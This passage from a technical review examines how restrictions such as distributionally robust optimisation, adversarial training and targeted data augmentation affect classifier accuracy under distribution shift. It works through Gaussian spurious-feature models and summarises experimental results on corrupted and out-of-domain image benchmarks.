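### One core feature and one spurious feature

Wang, Pan and Wang study this with a simple Gaussian model in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026). The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The core feature $z_1$ is $y\mu_1$ plus noise of variance one. The spurious feature $z_2$ agrees with the label in a fraction $\zeta$ of the examples, where it is $y\mu_2$ plus noise. In the rest, it is $-y\mu_2$ plus noise. The separability of a feature, $m=\mu^2$, measures how easily a classifier can tell its two clusters apart.

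Let both separabilities be 1, and let the spurious feature agree with the label in 95% of the training examples. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $z_1+\tau z_2$, where $\tau$ is the weight on the spurious feature relative to the core one. When the spurious feature agrees with the label, $y(z_1+\tau z_2)$ has mean $1+\tau$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$. When it disagrees, the mean is $1-\tau$. The accuracies in the two groups are therefore

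$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+\tau}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Equal weights give $\Phi(\sqrt2)=0.921$ and $\Phi(0)=0.5$. Accuracy on the training distribution is $0.95\times0.921+0.05\times0.5=0.900$. On balanced data, where the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time, it is $0.5\times0.921+0.5\times0.5=0.711$.

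| Classifier | Feature agrees | Feature disagrees | Training distribution | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only ($\tau=0$) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Most accurate in training ($\tau\approx0.76$) | 91.9% | 57.6% | 90.2% | 74.8% |
| Equal weights ($\tau=1$) | 92.1% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 71.1% |
| Spurious feature only | 84.1% | 15.9% | 80.7% | 50.0% |

A penalty that shrinks both weights in proportion leaves every entry in the table unchanged, because it doesn't change the sign of the score. A penalty on the spurious weight alone moves the trained classifier from the second row towards the first, which raises accuracy by up to 9.3 points on balanced data and lowers it by up to 6.1 points on the training distribution. An equally strong penalty on the core weight moves the classifier towards the last row. So a restriction helps on balanced data only if it removes the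 spurious direction without removing the core one.

Whether the restriction helps also depends on the size of the shift. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction $q$ of the test examples, the trained classifier has accuracy $0.919q+0.576(1-q)$. This exceeds 84.1%, the accuracy without the spurious feature, whenever $q$ is above about 0.77. Ignoring the spurious feature therefore lowers accuracy if its agreement with the label falls only from 95% to 80%.

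### Training against a ball of distributions

A developer who doesn't know which feature is spurious can try to prepare for every distribution close to the training data. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation does this by solving

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P)\le\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell(f(x),y),$$

where $\hat P$ is the distribution that puts equal weight on each training example. The Wasserstein distance $W_p$ measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, under the best possible plan. $W_1$ is the average distance moved, $W_2$ is the root-mean-square distance, and $W_\infty$ is the longest distance that any probability moves. The distributions within $\alpha$ of $\hat P$ form a ball.

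If the later data come from a distribution inside the ball, their expected loss is by definition at most the worst-case loss that training minimised. This guarantee holds for any function class and any cause of the shift. The radius has to cover sampling error as well as the shift, because the ball is centred on a finite sample.

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, show how this problem relates to adversarial training and to penalties. Under $W_\infty$, no example can move further than $\alpha$, so if labels cannot change, the worst distribution moves each training input to the position within that distance where the loss is highest. Minimizing the loss on that distribution is adversarial training with perturbation radius $\alpha$.

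Under $W_1$ an adversary can move a few examples very far, as long as the average distance stays within $\alpha$. For a linear classifier whose loss has steepest slope $L$ and approaches that slope at extreme scores, Gao and colleagues prove that

$$\sup_{W_1(Q,\hat P)\le\alpha}\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(y\,w\cdot x) = \frac1n\sum_i \ell(y_i\,w\cdot x_i) + \alpha L\|w\|_*.$$

The hinge and logistic losses qualify, with $L=1$. The result assumes that the labels are certain, which Gao and colleagues enforce by setting the distance between points with different labels to infinity. In regression they let the labels change as well as the inputs, and $\max(\|w\|_*,1)$ replaces $\|w\|_*$.

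Xu and colleagues' exact penalty for support vector machines required training data that no linear classifier separates. The $W_1$ result does not, because a distribution can split an example and move only a tiny fraction $p$ of its probability. Suppose that the example's score must fall by $g$ before the hinge loss starts to rise. Moving the fraction $p$ by a distance $\alpha/p$ raises the average loss by

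$$p\left(\frac{\alpha}{p}\|w\|_* - g\right) = \alpha\|w\|_* - pg,$$

which approaches the full penalty as $p$ goes to zero. The exact penalty therefore comes from an extreme kind of shift, in which a vanishing share of the data moves an enormous distance.

Squared error grows faster than distance, so its worst case under $W_1$ is infinite unless the weights are zero. Under $W_2$ it is finite. If only the inputs can move, Gao and colleagues' duality formula gives

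$$\sup_{W_2(Q,\hat P)\le\alpha}\mathbb{E}_Q\,(y-w\cdot x)^2 = \left(\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2} + \alpha\|w\|_*\right)^2.$$

This resembles the dual form of adversarial training, but it uses the root-mean-square residual instead of the individual residuals because the adversary can move examples with large residuals further than others.

For nonlinear models the equivalence is approximate. Gao and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the worst-case loss approaches the ordinary loss plus $\alpha$ times a $p$-dependent measure of the loss gradient's size as the radius shrinks. The last two columns of the table show this measure for the two example networks from the previous section.

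| Distance | What the radius limits | Measure of slope | Slope 1 everywhere | Slope 100 at 1% of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_\infty$ | Longest move | Average | 1 | 1 |
| $W_2$ | Root-mean-square move | Root mean square | 1 | 10 |
| $W_1$ | Average move | Largest | 1 | 100 |

The gradient penalty that approximates adversarial training penalizes the average slope, which suits shifts that move every example a little. The Lipschitz penalty penalizes the largest slope, which suits shifts that can move a few examples a lot.

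The Lipschitz version also gives an upper bound at any radius. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ as a function of the data, a shift of $W_1$ distance $\alpha$ can raise the expected loss by at most $\alpha L$. But, as before, nobody can compute $L$ for a large network.

### What a large ball contains

In the two-feature example, the ball must have a radius of at least 0.9 to include the balanced distribution, because that is its $W_1$ distance from the training distribution if labels cannot change. The average of $yz_2$ is 0.9 in the training distribution and 0 on balanced data, so examples must move by at least 0.9 on average. Switching 45% of the examples from agreement to disagreement moves each of those examples by 2, which gives an average of exactly 0.9.

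A ball of that radius covers the shift, but it also contains the distribution in which 45% of the examples have their core feature reversed and keep their labels. Those labels are wrong, because the core feature determines the class. Both changes are equally large under this distance, so a developer who protects the model against one also protects it against the other.

This can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. An adversary uses the least budget per error by moving the examples closest to the decision boundary just across it. With an average budget of 0.9 in the 2-norm, the adversary reduces the core-only classifier's accuracy to about 6% and the equal-weight classifier's to about 17%. The equal-weight classifier does better because most examples lie further from its boundary. A developer who selects by worst-case accuracy over the ball would choose the equal-weight classifier, although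 it scores 71% on balanced data and the core-only classifier scores 84%. The guarantee still holds for both classifiers, but it is far too weak to show which is better.

A distance that counts changes in the core feature more heavily than changes in the spurious one would help. If the distance is $10|\Delta z_1|+|\Delta z_2|$, the dual norm is $\max(|w_1|/10,\,|w_2|)$, which penalises the spurious weight ten times as heavily as the core weight. As the factor of 10 is increased without limit, only $|w_2|$ remains. But choosing this distance requires the same knowledge as designing an augmentation that alters only the spurious feature.

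Small balls, by contrast, exclude many real shifts. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniform brightness change of 0.1 moves every pixel by about 25 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, about three times the radius of 8 that Mądry and colleagues used in training. A model may still handle such a change well, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### From input robustness to out-of-distribution error

In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) use the idea of a ball to derive a bound for models trained on finite samples. They call a model input-robust if the worst alteration of each input within a given radius changes the loss only slightly, on average over the training examples. Their theorem concerns covariate shift.

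Let the loss lie between 0 and $M$. Suppose that alterations of max-norm size up to $2r$ change the loss by at most $\kappa$ on average over the training set. Then with probability at least $1-\theta$, for every distribution within $W_\infty$ distance $r$ of the training distribution, the gap between its worst possible expected loss and the training loss is at most

$$\kappa + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\ln2 + 2\ln(1/\theta)}{n}}.$$

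Here $d$ is the number of inputs and $D$ is the largest 1-norm distance between two possible inputs. The first term is smaller when the model is more robust. The second accounts for the finite sample and does not depend on the size of the network. Yi and colleagues consider this an advantage over bounds based on the capacity of the function class.

However, the second term is enormous for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so $D$ can be as large as 3,072. At $r=8/255$ the exponent is about 6.2 million, and the first term of the numerator has about 24 million digits. No dataset could bring the bound below $M$, the largest possible loss. A larger radius reduces the exponent but makes it harder for any useful model to be robust. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not cover distant distributions such as ImageNet-R, a test set of cartoons and other renditions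 of familiar objects.

The $W_2$ version requires robustness over a larger radius, $2r/\kappa$, because a few examples can move much further than the root-mean-square limit. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, this radius grows to cover the whole input space, so the model's loss must become almost constant.

Yi and colleagues then prove that adversarial training finds an input-robust model. They assume that the adversarial objective has no stationary points except global minima, that its lowest value is close to zero, and that the loss is strongly concave in the alteration, meaning that it curves downward in every direction around each training input. Strong concavity fails even for linear models with squared or logistic loss, which are convex in the input. A smooth function is nearly linear over short distances but need not curve downward, so keeping alterations small does not justify the assumption,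 although Yi and colleagues call it reasonable in that case. Their objective also keeps the original label on every altered input, so it measures the right loss only if no permitted alteration changes the correct label.

The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Yi and colleagues trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested the networks on CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C, copies of the two test sets with 15 kinds of artificial corruption such as noise, blur and fog. The CIFAR10-C figures are for the most severe level of corruption, and the ImageNet-C figures are averages over five levels.

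| Test images | Ordinary training | 2-norm adversarial training | Max-norm adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR10-C, average | 57.8% | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR10-C, Gaussian noise | 34.8% | 70.4% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR10-C, fog | 67.0% | 51.1% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR10-C, contrast | 36.8% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| ImageNet, unaltered | 74.0% | 73.7% | 68.4% |
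| ImageNet-C, average | 15.0% | 36.3% | 33.4% |

Adversarial training greatly improves accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images but substantially lowers it on foggy and low-contrast ones, so the average combines large gains with substantial losses. One plausible reason for the losses is that lowering the contrast shrinks all the differences between images, and a network trained not to respond to small differences may then miss the ones that identify the object. Yi and colleagues suggest that these corruptions rescale the adversarial perturbation. On ImageNet-C, the gain of about 20 points may overstate the benefit because the baseline looks low. The ordinary network scores only 33.7% on images with altered brightness, averaged over mild and severe changes.

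Accuracy on CIFAR10-C rose and then fell as Yi and colleagues increased the perturbation radius. They attribute the fall to lower accuracy on unaltered images.

They also fine-tuned the language model BERT on one kind of text and tested it on another, with the adversary altering the numerical representations of words. Max-norm adversarial training improved the out-of-distribution score in seven of eight comparisons and 2-norm training in six, mostly by one or two points. A model trained on short expert film reviews and tested on long amateur ones rose from 90.1% to 91.3% with max-norm training. These shifts in genre are not small movements of individual examples, so the results support adversarial training but hardly test the theorem.

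Another theorem covers pre-training, in which a model learns from a large dataset before training on the data of interest. It bounds the pre-trained model's worst-case loss near the distribution of interest by its worst-case loss near the pre-training distribution, plus $2M$ times the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is 1 when the distributions don't overlap, and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss once the distance passes one half. In the matching experiment, adversarial pre-training on ImageNet followed by ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gave 70.7% on CIFAR10-C, versus 69.7% after ordinary pre-training.

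### Augmentation that alters only the spurious features

Norm-bounded adversarial training doesn't use knowledge of which features are spurious, but an augmentation can if its designer has it. In an appendix on domain adaptation, Yang, Dong and colleagues prove how much this knowledge helps in linear regression. Each input combines $d_{\text{core}}$ core directions, which determine the label up to noise of variance $\sigma^2$, with $d_{\text{sp}}$ spurious directions. The augmentation changes inputs only along the spurious directions, and the augmented copies together vary along all of them.

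A hard consistency constraint then sets every spurious weight to zero. With enough varied training data, the excess error on the test distribution is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d_{\text{core}}}{n}.$$

This bound does not depend on how the spurious features behave after the shift. Plain training on the augmented data has at least the same excess error plus a positive term multiplied by $c$, the smallest variance of the spurious features in any direction on the test data. This lower bound assumes that the spurious features are uncorrelated with the label noise after the shift. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily large, so can the excess error from leaving some weight on the spurious features.

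The two-input regression model from the start of the report, where $y=x_1+u$ and $x_2=u$ in training, shows how this happens. Suppose the augmentation doubles $x_2$ and keeps the label. Plain training on equal numbers of originals and augmented copies leaves $w_1=1$ but reduces $w_2$ from 1 to 0.6, as in the earlier doubling example.

After the shift, let $x_2$ be independent noise of variance $v$. Training without augmentation gives $w_2=1$ and an error of $1+v$. Plain augmented training has an error of $1+0.36v$, and the consistency constraint has an error of 1. At $v=100$ these errors are 101, 37 and 1. Plain augmented training therefore removes almost two thirds of the error added by the noise, and more data drawn in the same way would not remove the rest.

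In Yang, Dong and colleagues' own example, the spurious features don't help to predict the label. They multiply a Gaussian vector by the sign of the label noise to produce these features. A Gaussian vector centred at zero has the same distribution when its sign is reversed, so the features are independent of the noise. The lower bound they derive for the extra error in this example shrinks as $1/n$. Their general theorem also covers features that do predict the training labels, as $x_2$ does in the calculation above.

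The main requirement is that the augmentation covers every spurious direction. If the developer randomises an image's colour but not its background, the constraint still permits functions that use the background. An augmentation that also changes core features would be misspecified.

### When an adversary shifts weight to the core feature

Earlier work by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. Wang and colleagues use the Gaussian model to ask when this happens and when the opposite does. The adversary in real adversarial training responds to the current model at every step, which makes the result hard to calculate. They therefore study a two-stage substitute:

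1. Train a linear classifier on the original data.
2. Perturb every training example once in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin.
3. Train a second linear classifier on the perturbed data, and test it on unaltered, balanced data.

If each feature is a single number and the first classifier gave both features positive weights, then for a max-norm perturbation of radius $\varepsilon$, the most accurate second classifier has weights proportional to $\mu_1-\varepsilon$ and $c\mu_2-\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues find $c$ by numerically solving an equation that involves the agreement rate, the separabilities and the radius.

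Replacing both classifiers with least-squares fits gives a formula that explains the pattern. A feature's average signal is the mean of its value times the label. This is $\mu_1$ for the core feature but only $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$ for the spurious one, because the examples where it disagrees with the label cancel some of those where it agrees. The max-norm adversary subtracts $\varepsilon$ from both averages, and the relative weight on the spurious feature becomes

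$$\tau = \frac1v\cdot\frac{(2\zeta-1)\mu_2-\varepsilon}{\mu_1-\varepsilon}, \qquad v = 1+4\zeta(1-\zeta)\mu_2^2.$$

Subtracting the same amount from both averages removes a larger share of the smaller one. For small radii, the perturbation therefore shifts weight to the core feature exactly when $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2<\mu_1$. This requires $\mu_2$ to be less than $2.5\mu_1$ at 70% agreement, and less than about $1.02\mu_1$ at 99% agreement.

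A 2-norm adversary instead perturbs each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. Examples whose spurious feature disagrees with the label add variance to that feature within each class, so least squares gives it a smaller weight than its average signal alone would justify. The perturbation therefore removes a share $s$ of the core feature's signal but only $s/v$ of the spurious feature's. Because $v > 1$, the relative weight on the spurious feature always rises.

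The next table shows the results of these least-squares formulas for four cases, with a max-norm radius of 0.2 and a 2-norm radius of $0.2\sqrt2$. Wang and colleagues use the same scaling to make the two perturbations comparable in size.

| Agreement in training | $\mu_1$ (core) | $\mu_2$ (spurious) | Balanced accuracy, unperturbed | Max-norm | 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 83.0% | 83.7% | 82.6% |
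| 95% | 1 | 1 | 74.8% | 75.2% | 74.2% |
| 99% | 2 | 1 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| 99% | 1 | 2 | 55.0% | 54.2% | 54.8% |

Wang and colleagues find the same pattern with their exact classifier. Max-norm perturbations raise balanced accuracy over a broad range of separabilities when the spurious correlation is moderate. When the correlation is extreme, these perturbations help only if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. Perturbations in the 2-norm do not consistently improve balanced accuracy.

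Wang and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features, first with the two-stage procedure and then with standard adversarial training. Both sets of results matched the theory except for scattered gains under 2-norm perturbations, which they attribute to noise.

The effect can be very small. In the least-squares version of the 70% case, the radius of 0.01 used in Wang and colleagues' theoretical maps raises balanced accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points. At larger radii, the two-stage procedure can behave differently from real adversarial training. In the same case, a radius above 0.4 makes the second classifier's spurious weight negative, because the perturbation direction stays fixed. In real adversarial training, the perturbation would reverse once the weight changed sign, which would tend to hold the weight at zero.

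All these results concern linear classifiers on synthetic data whose features are already separate. A neural network has to construct its features from pixels, and adversarial training may change which features it constructs. Wang and colleagues note that separability is hard to measure in real data, so a developer can't easily check in advance which row of the table applies.

### Conditions for a restriction to help

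- The restriction must lower the weight on the spurious feature relative to the core feature. In the two-feature example, removing the spurious feature raises balanced accuracy from 74.8% to 84.1%, while removing the core feature lowers it to 50%.
- The spurious correlation must weaken enough after the shift. In the same example, ignoring the spurious feature pays off only if it agrees with the label in fewer than about 77% of test cases.
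- A designed augmentation must alter every spurious direction and no core direction, and training must enforce equal outputs on originals and copies. Yang, Dong and colleagues' theorem then makes the error bound independent of how the spurious features behave after the shift, for linear regression.
- A guarantee from training against a ball requires the later distribution to lie inside it, as in Gao and colleagues' formulation. In addition, Yi and colleagues' argument for adversarial training needs the correct label to stay the same under every permitted alteration.
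- For a linear classifier, a max-norm adversary helps if the spurious correlation is moderate, or if the core feature is easier to separate. Wang and colleagues' analysis supports this for small perturbations, and finds no consistent benefit from 2-norm ones.

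## Experiments with random and designed augmentations

In the linear theory, an augmentation helps under distribution shift if it alters every spurious direction and no core direction. Nobody can list those directions for a photograph or a sentence, so researchers change only the augmentation and measure out-of-distribution accuracy.

Augmentation can improve performance under distribution shift in two ways. The model may become invariant to the altered feature, so that its predictions stay the same even when the feature changes in ways absent from training. Alternatively, the augmentation may cover the test condition by producing training examples that resemble the test examples. Coverage restricts the learned function only near the augmented examples, so a gain from coverage should shrink when the test condition changes.

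### AugMix and DeepAugment

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C, the test sets of artificially corrupted images. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced an augmentation that later studies often use for comparison. It makes each altered copy in three steps:

1. Draw three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels.
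2. Apply each chain to the original image and average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend that average with the original in a random proportion.

Blending keeps the augmented copy recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can degrade an image badly. Training uses consistency regularisation with the Jensen-Shannon divergence as the penalty, which measures how far the predictions for the original and two augmented copies lie from their average. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that also appear among the test corruptions, such as contrast and brightness changes.

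AugMix reduced the error on CIFAR10-C, averaged over four network architectures, from 29.0% with ordinary crops and flips to 12.5%. The error was 23.5% with mixup and 30.2% with cutout, which was slightly worse than crops and flips alone. On ImageNet-C, where each error is conventionally divided by that of AlexNet, an older network, AugMix reduced the average from 80.6% to 68.4%. It also reduced the error on unaltered ImageNet images from 23.9% to 22.4%.

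Hendrycks and colleagues then removed the parts of the method one at a time, using a single architecture.

| Training | CIFAR10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with consistency penalty | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Blended chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Blended chains, with consistency penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

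The penalty adds two to four points. On CIFAR10-C, training with a single random chain of augmentations and no penalty gives 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained, so most of the improvement comes from training on varied copies of the images.

DeepAugment, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020), passes each training image through two networks, one built for image compression and one for sharpening. It first randomly alters each network's weights and internal signals, for instance by setting some to zero or reversing their sign. The resulting images still show the same object, but with distorted textures and colours. The classifier trains on the original images and both distorted copies.

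### Gains follow the similarity between augmentation and corruption

A test may not be independent of the augmentation even when the augmentation leaves out the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on one kind of transformation at a time and tested them on motion blur, which none of the augmentations included. Geometric transformations helped a lot, but colour transformations didn't help. This is because the training procedure overlaid several transformed copies of each picture, and slightly shifted copies look like a blur when overlaid.

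To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues took a network trained with default augmentation and recorded how a transformation $t$ changes its last hidden layer, averaged over 100 images. Call this average change $\phi(t)$. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a\in S}\big\|\phi(a)-\mathbb{E}_c\,\phi(c)\big\|,$$

where $S$ contains 100,000 transformations sampled from the scheme and $c$ ranges over random versions of the corruption. They trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR10-C, the rank correlation between this distance and the test error was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because the features represent such a simple change poorly.

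The formula uses the closest sample instead of the average one because a few similar examples can be enough to prepare a network for a test condition. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of images, some with impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels) and others with motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained the noise. A reader who looks only at typical augmented images could therefore easily miss the overlap between the training data and the test condition.

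If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike the usual ones. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept ten that lay far from the usual ones in the feature space. They set the severities so that a network trained with default augmentation had about the same error on both sets. They averaged ten runs on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, except for DeepAugment, where they used the published models. The table gives the fall in error relative to default augmentation, in percentage points.

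| Augmentation | Data | Gain on the usual corruptions | Gain on the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | CIFAR-10 | 15.9 | 11.1 |
| AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| AugMix | ImageNet | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AutoAugment | ImageNet | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | ImageNet | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment | ImageNet | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | ImageNet | 17.1 | 9.4 |

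AutoAugment is an automatically chosen augmentation policy. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a random square of the image, so it resembles the noise corruptions in the usual benchmark. On the new corruptions, it kept one eighth of its ImageNet gain, while AugMix kept 60% of its gain on ImageNet and 70% on CIFAR-10. Five networks whose robustness comes mainly from their architecture or extra training data showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions are not simply harder than the usual ones.

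The remaining gains are uneven. Without two of the ten new ImageNet corruptions, a checkerboard pattern and a noise that resembles impulse noise, the error is 57.4% with default augmentation, 57.3% with AutoAugment, 57.2% with Patch Gaussian and 54.3% with AugMix.

Coverage accounts for nearly all of the benefit of narrow augmentations, but its role in AugMix and DeepAugment is less clear. Mintun and colleagues suggest that a broad scheme is more likely to contain something close to any given corruption, which would still be coverage, but of a wider area. They also mention that the spatial frequencies an alteration affects can influence the error independently of how similar the augmentation is to the corruption.

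### Newer work on corrupted images

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still lists augmentation among the dominant directions in research on corruption robustness, along with ensembles, training recipes that combine augmentation with other regularisation, and fine-tuning of the parts of a network that corruption affects most. Its measurements with noise and fog suggest that features that survive corruption become scarcer in deeper layers, so augmenting the input may leave much of the damage in place.

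*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) proposes that an augmentation works if it produces many copies close to the original image, an alternative to explanations based on similarity to the test set. The experiments compare ordinary training with AugMix, RandAugment, PixMix, DeepAugment and StyleAug on corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of visual style. Each method that sometimes produced copies near the original beat ordinary training overall. StyleAug, which repaints images in other styles, produced no nearby copies and did not improve robustness.

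The two accounts are compatible for mild corruptions, because a mildly corrupted image is close to the original. They are harder to reconcile with earlier results on style transfer. Mintun and colleagues found that joint training on ordinary and repainted ImageNet photographs lowered the ImageNet-C error from 58.1% to 52.4%. Style transfer may have helped there because the training set also included the unaltered photographs. In the newer comparison, StyleAug was the only one of five methods to fail, so the failure could be due to its images being far from the originals or to something else unusual about the method.

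### Artworks, storefronts and clothing

Simulated corruptions are a convenient substitute for the shifts that occur in deployment. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected new test sets to measure how far the gains on these corruptions carry over to other shifts. One, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Another contains Google StreetView photographs of shop fronts in France, for networks trained on similar photographs from the United States, Mexico and Canada. The table gives the errors of 50-layer networks.

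| Training | ImageNet photographs (200 classes) | ImageNet-R | Shop fronts, same countries | Shop fronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Multiplicative noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

DeepAugment combined with AugMix lowered the ImageNet-R error to 53.2%. DeepAugment alone lowered it about as much as adding layers did; a 152-layer network with ordinary training reached 58.7%. However, DeepAugment raised the error by 2.4 points on French shop fronts and by 3.3 points on the ordinary test set.

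ImageNet-R changes textures, which style transfer and DeepAugment scramble. French shops differ in architecture and design, which none of these augmentations changes. Invariance plausibly explains the ImageNet-R gains, since DeepAugment doesn't produce toys or embroidery, but a network that relies less on texture should do better on both. The augmentations may also cover part of ImageNet-R, because a distorted photograph can look like a painting. In either case, the restriction on the function class concerns texture, so there is no reason to expect it to help with a change of country.

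The other two test sets fit this reading. Every method that reduced the error on simulated corruptions also reduced it on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. AugMix raised the average precision score from 55.1 to 57.3 on clothing photographs with altered size, viewpoint, zoom and occlusion, and from 77.6 to 80.4 on the ordinary test set, so the model improved in general, with no additional benefit under the shift.

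### Targeted augmentations

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, designed augmentations around the features that vary between domains. They trained on data from several domains, each a single camera, hospital or microphone, and tested on domains absent from training. Some of the varying features are spurious, such as the position of a tree in front of a fixed camera, but others are useful in every domain. For example, a background that reveals the habitat helps to identify an animal, especially one that is blurred or half hidden, because some species can be ruled out, such as elephants in a Guatemalan forest.

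| Dataset | Task | Training domains | Randomised | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | 243 cameras | Details of the background | Habitat |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue images | 3 hospitals | Colour of the stain | Tissue features related to cancer stage |
| BirdCalls | Name the bird in a recording | 9 microphones | Background noise and recording level | Sounds typical of the region |

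For iWildCam, the augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from a camera that photographed the same species. For BirdCalls, it pastes the call into another recording from the same region and varies the colours of the spectrogram (the picture of the sound that the network receives) to imitate different recording levels. For Camelyon17, it varies the colours of the two dyes that laboratories use to stain the tissue.

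A linear model explains why selectivity should matter. Suppose that there are $D$ training domains and $p$ features that differ between domains, with $D<p$. Each domain comes with one fixed combination of useful and spurious features, so the learner can't tell which of them predicts the label, however many examples it sees from each domain. Let $E$ be the excess error of a model that ignores all $p$ features. Gao and colleagues prove that without augmentation the expected excess error is at least

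$$\Big(1-\frac{D}{p}\Big)E.$$

An augmentation that randomises all $p$ features gives an excess error of exactly $E$, and adding domains doesn't reduce it. A targeted augmentation randomises only the spurious features, and its excess error shrinks roughly as $(\log D)/D$ once there are enough domains for the number of useful features. The simulations used 5 useful and 500 spurious features, and the features varied ten times as much between domains as within them. The theorems imply that, with 200 domains, the excess error is at least 60% of $E$ without augmentation and below 6% of $E$ with a targeted augmentation.

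Generic augmentations such as mirroring alter features that are unrelated to both the label and the domain. With unlimited examples per domain, they leave the linear model unchanged. In simulations with only 5,000 examples, they reduced the error because they stopped the model from memorising examples. The remaining error fell slowly as the number of domains grew.

The results on real data follow the same order. Scores are percentages on test domains. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over the classes.

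| Training | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy | BirdCalls, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| Mixup | 28.9 | 69.4 | 26.3 |
| Best generic augmentation | 33.3 | 75.3 | 31.8 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |
| Repeated runs | 5 | 20 | 20 |

RandAugment, which applies random image operations, was the best generic method on the first two datasets, and random frequency filters were the best on the third. Each method was tuned with ten runs. Repeated runs matter most on Camelyon17, where the standard error without augmentation was 2.6 points over 20 runs. This implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 12 points. One lucky run could have reversed a ranking of the weaker methods, but it is very unlikely that it could have reversed the 15-point lead.

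Gao and colleagues tested how much keeping the habitat helps by running the augmentations without that restriction. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera scored 34.7 on iWildCam, and pasting bird calls into recordings from any region scored 33.7 on BirdCalls. Randomising the background therefore accounted for 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained on iWildCam and 5.9 of the 10.0 gained on BirdCalls. Keeping the habitat accounted for the other 1.8 and 4.1 points. On the BirdCalls training microphones, the unselective version scored 76.0 and the selective one 75.6, so a developer who checked only those microphones would have had no reason to prefer the selective version.

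The iWildCam result is good evidence for invariance to background. The pasted backgrounds all come from training cameras, and the test cameras show different places, so the augmentation teaches the model little about those places. The Camelyon17 result is more ambiguous because random variations in stain colour may well reproduce the colours of the test hospital, and no experiment separates that possibility from a general invariance to stain colour.

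Augmentation improves performance less when the starting model is stronger. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a large model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, and averaged the results over five runs. The targeted augmentation raised its Camelyon17 accuracy from 96.0% to 97.1% and its iWildCam score from 43.5 to 45.5. Even without the augmentation, CLIP was more accurate on Camelyon17 than the smaller network was with it.

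### Ordinary training against specialised methods

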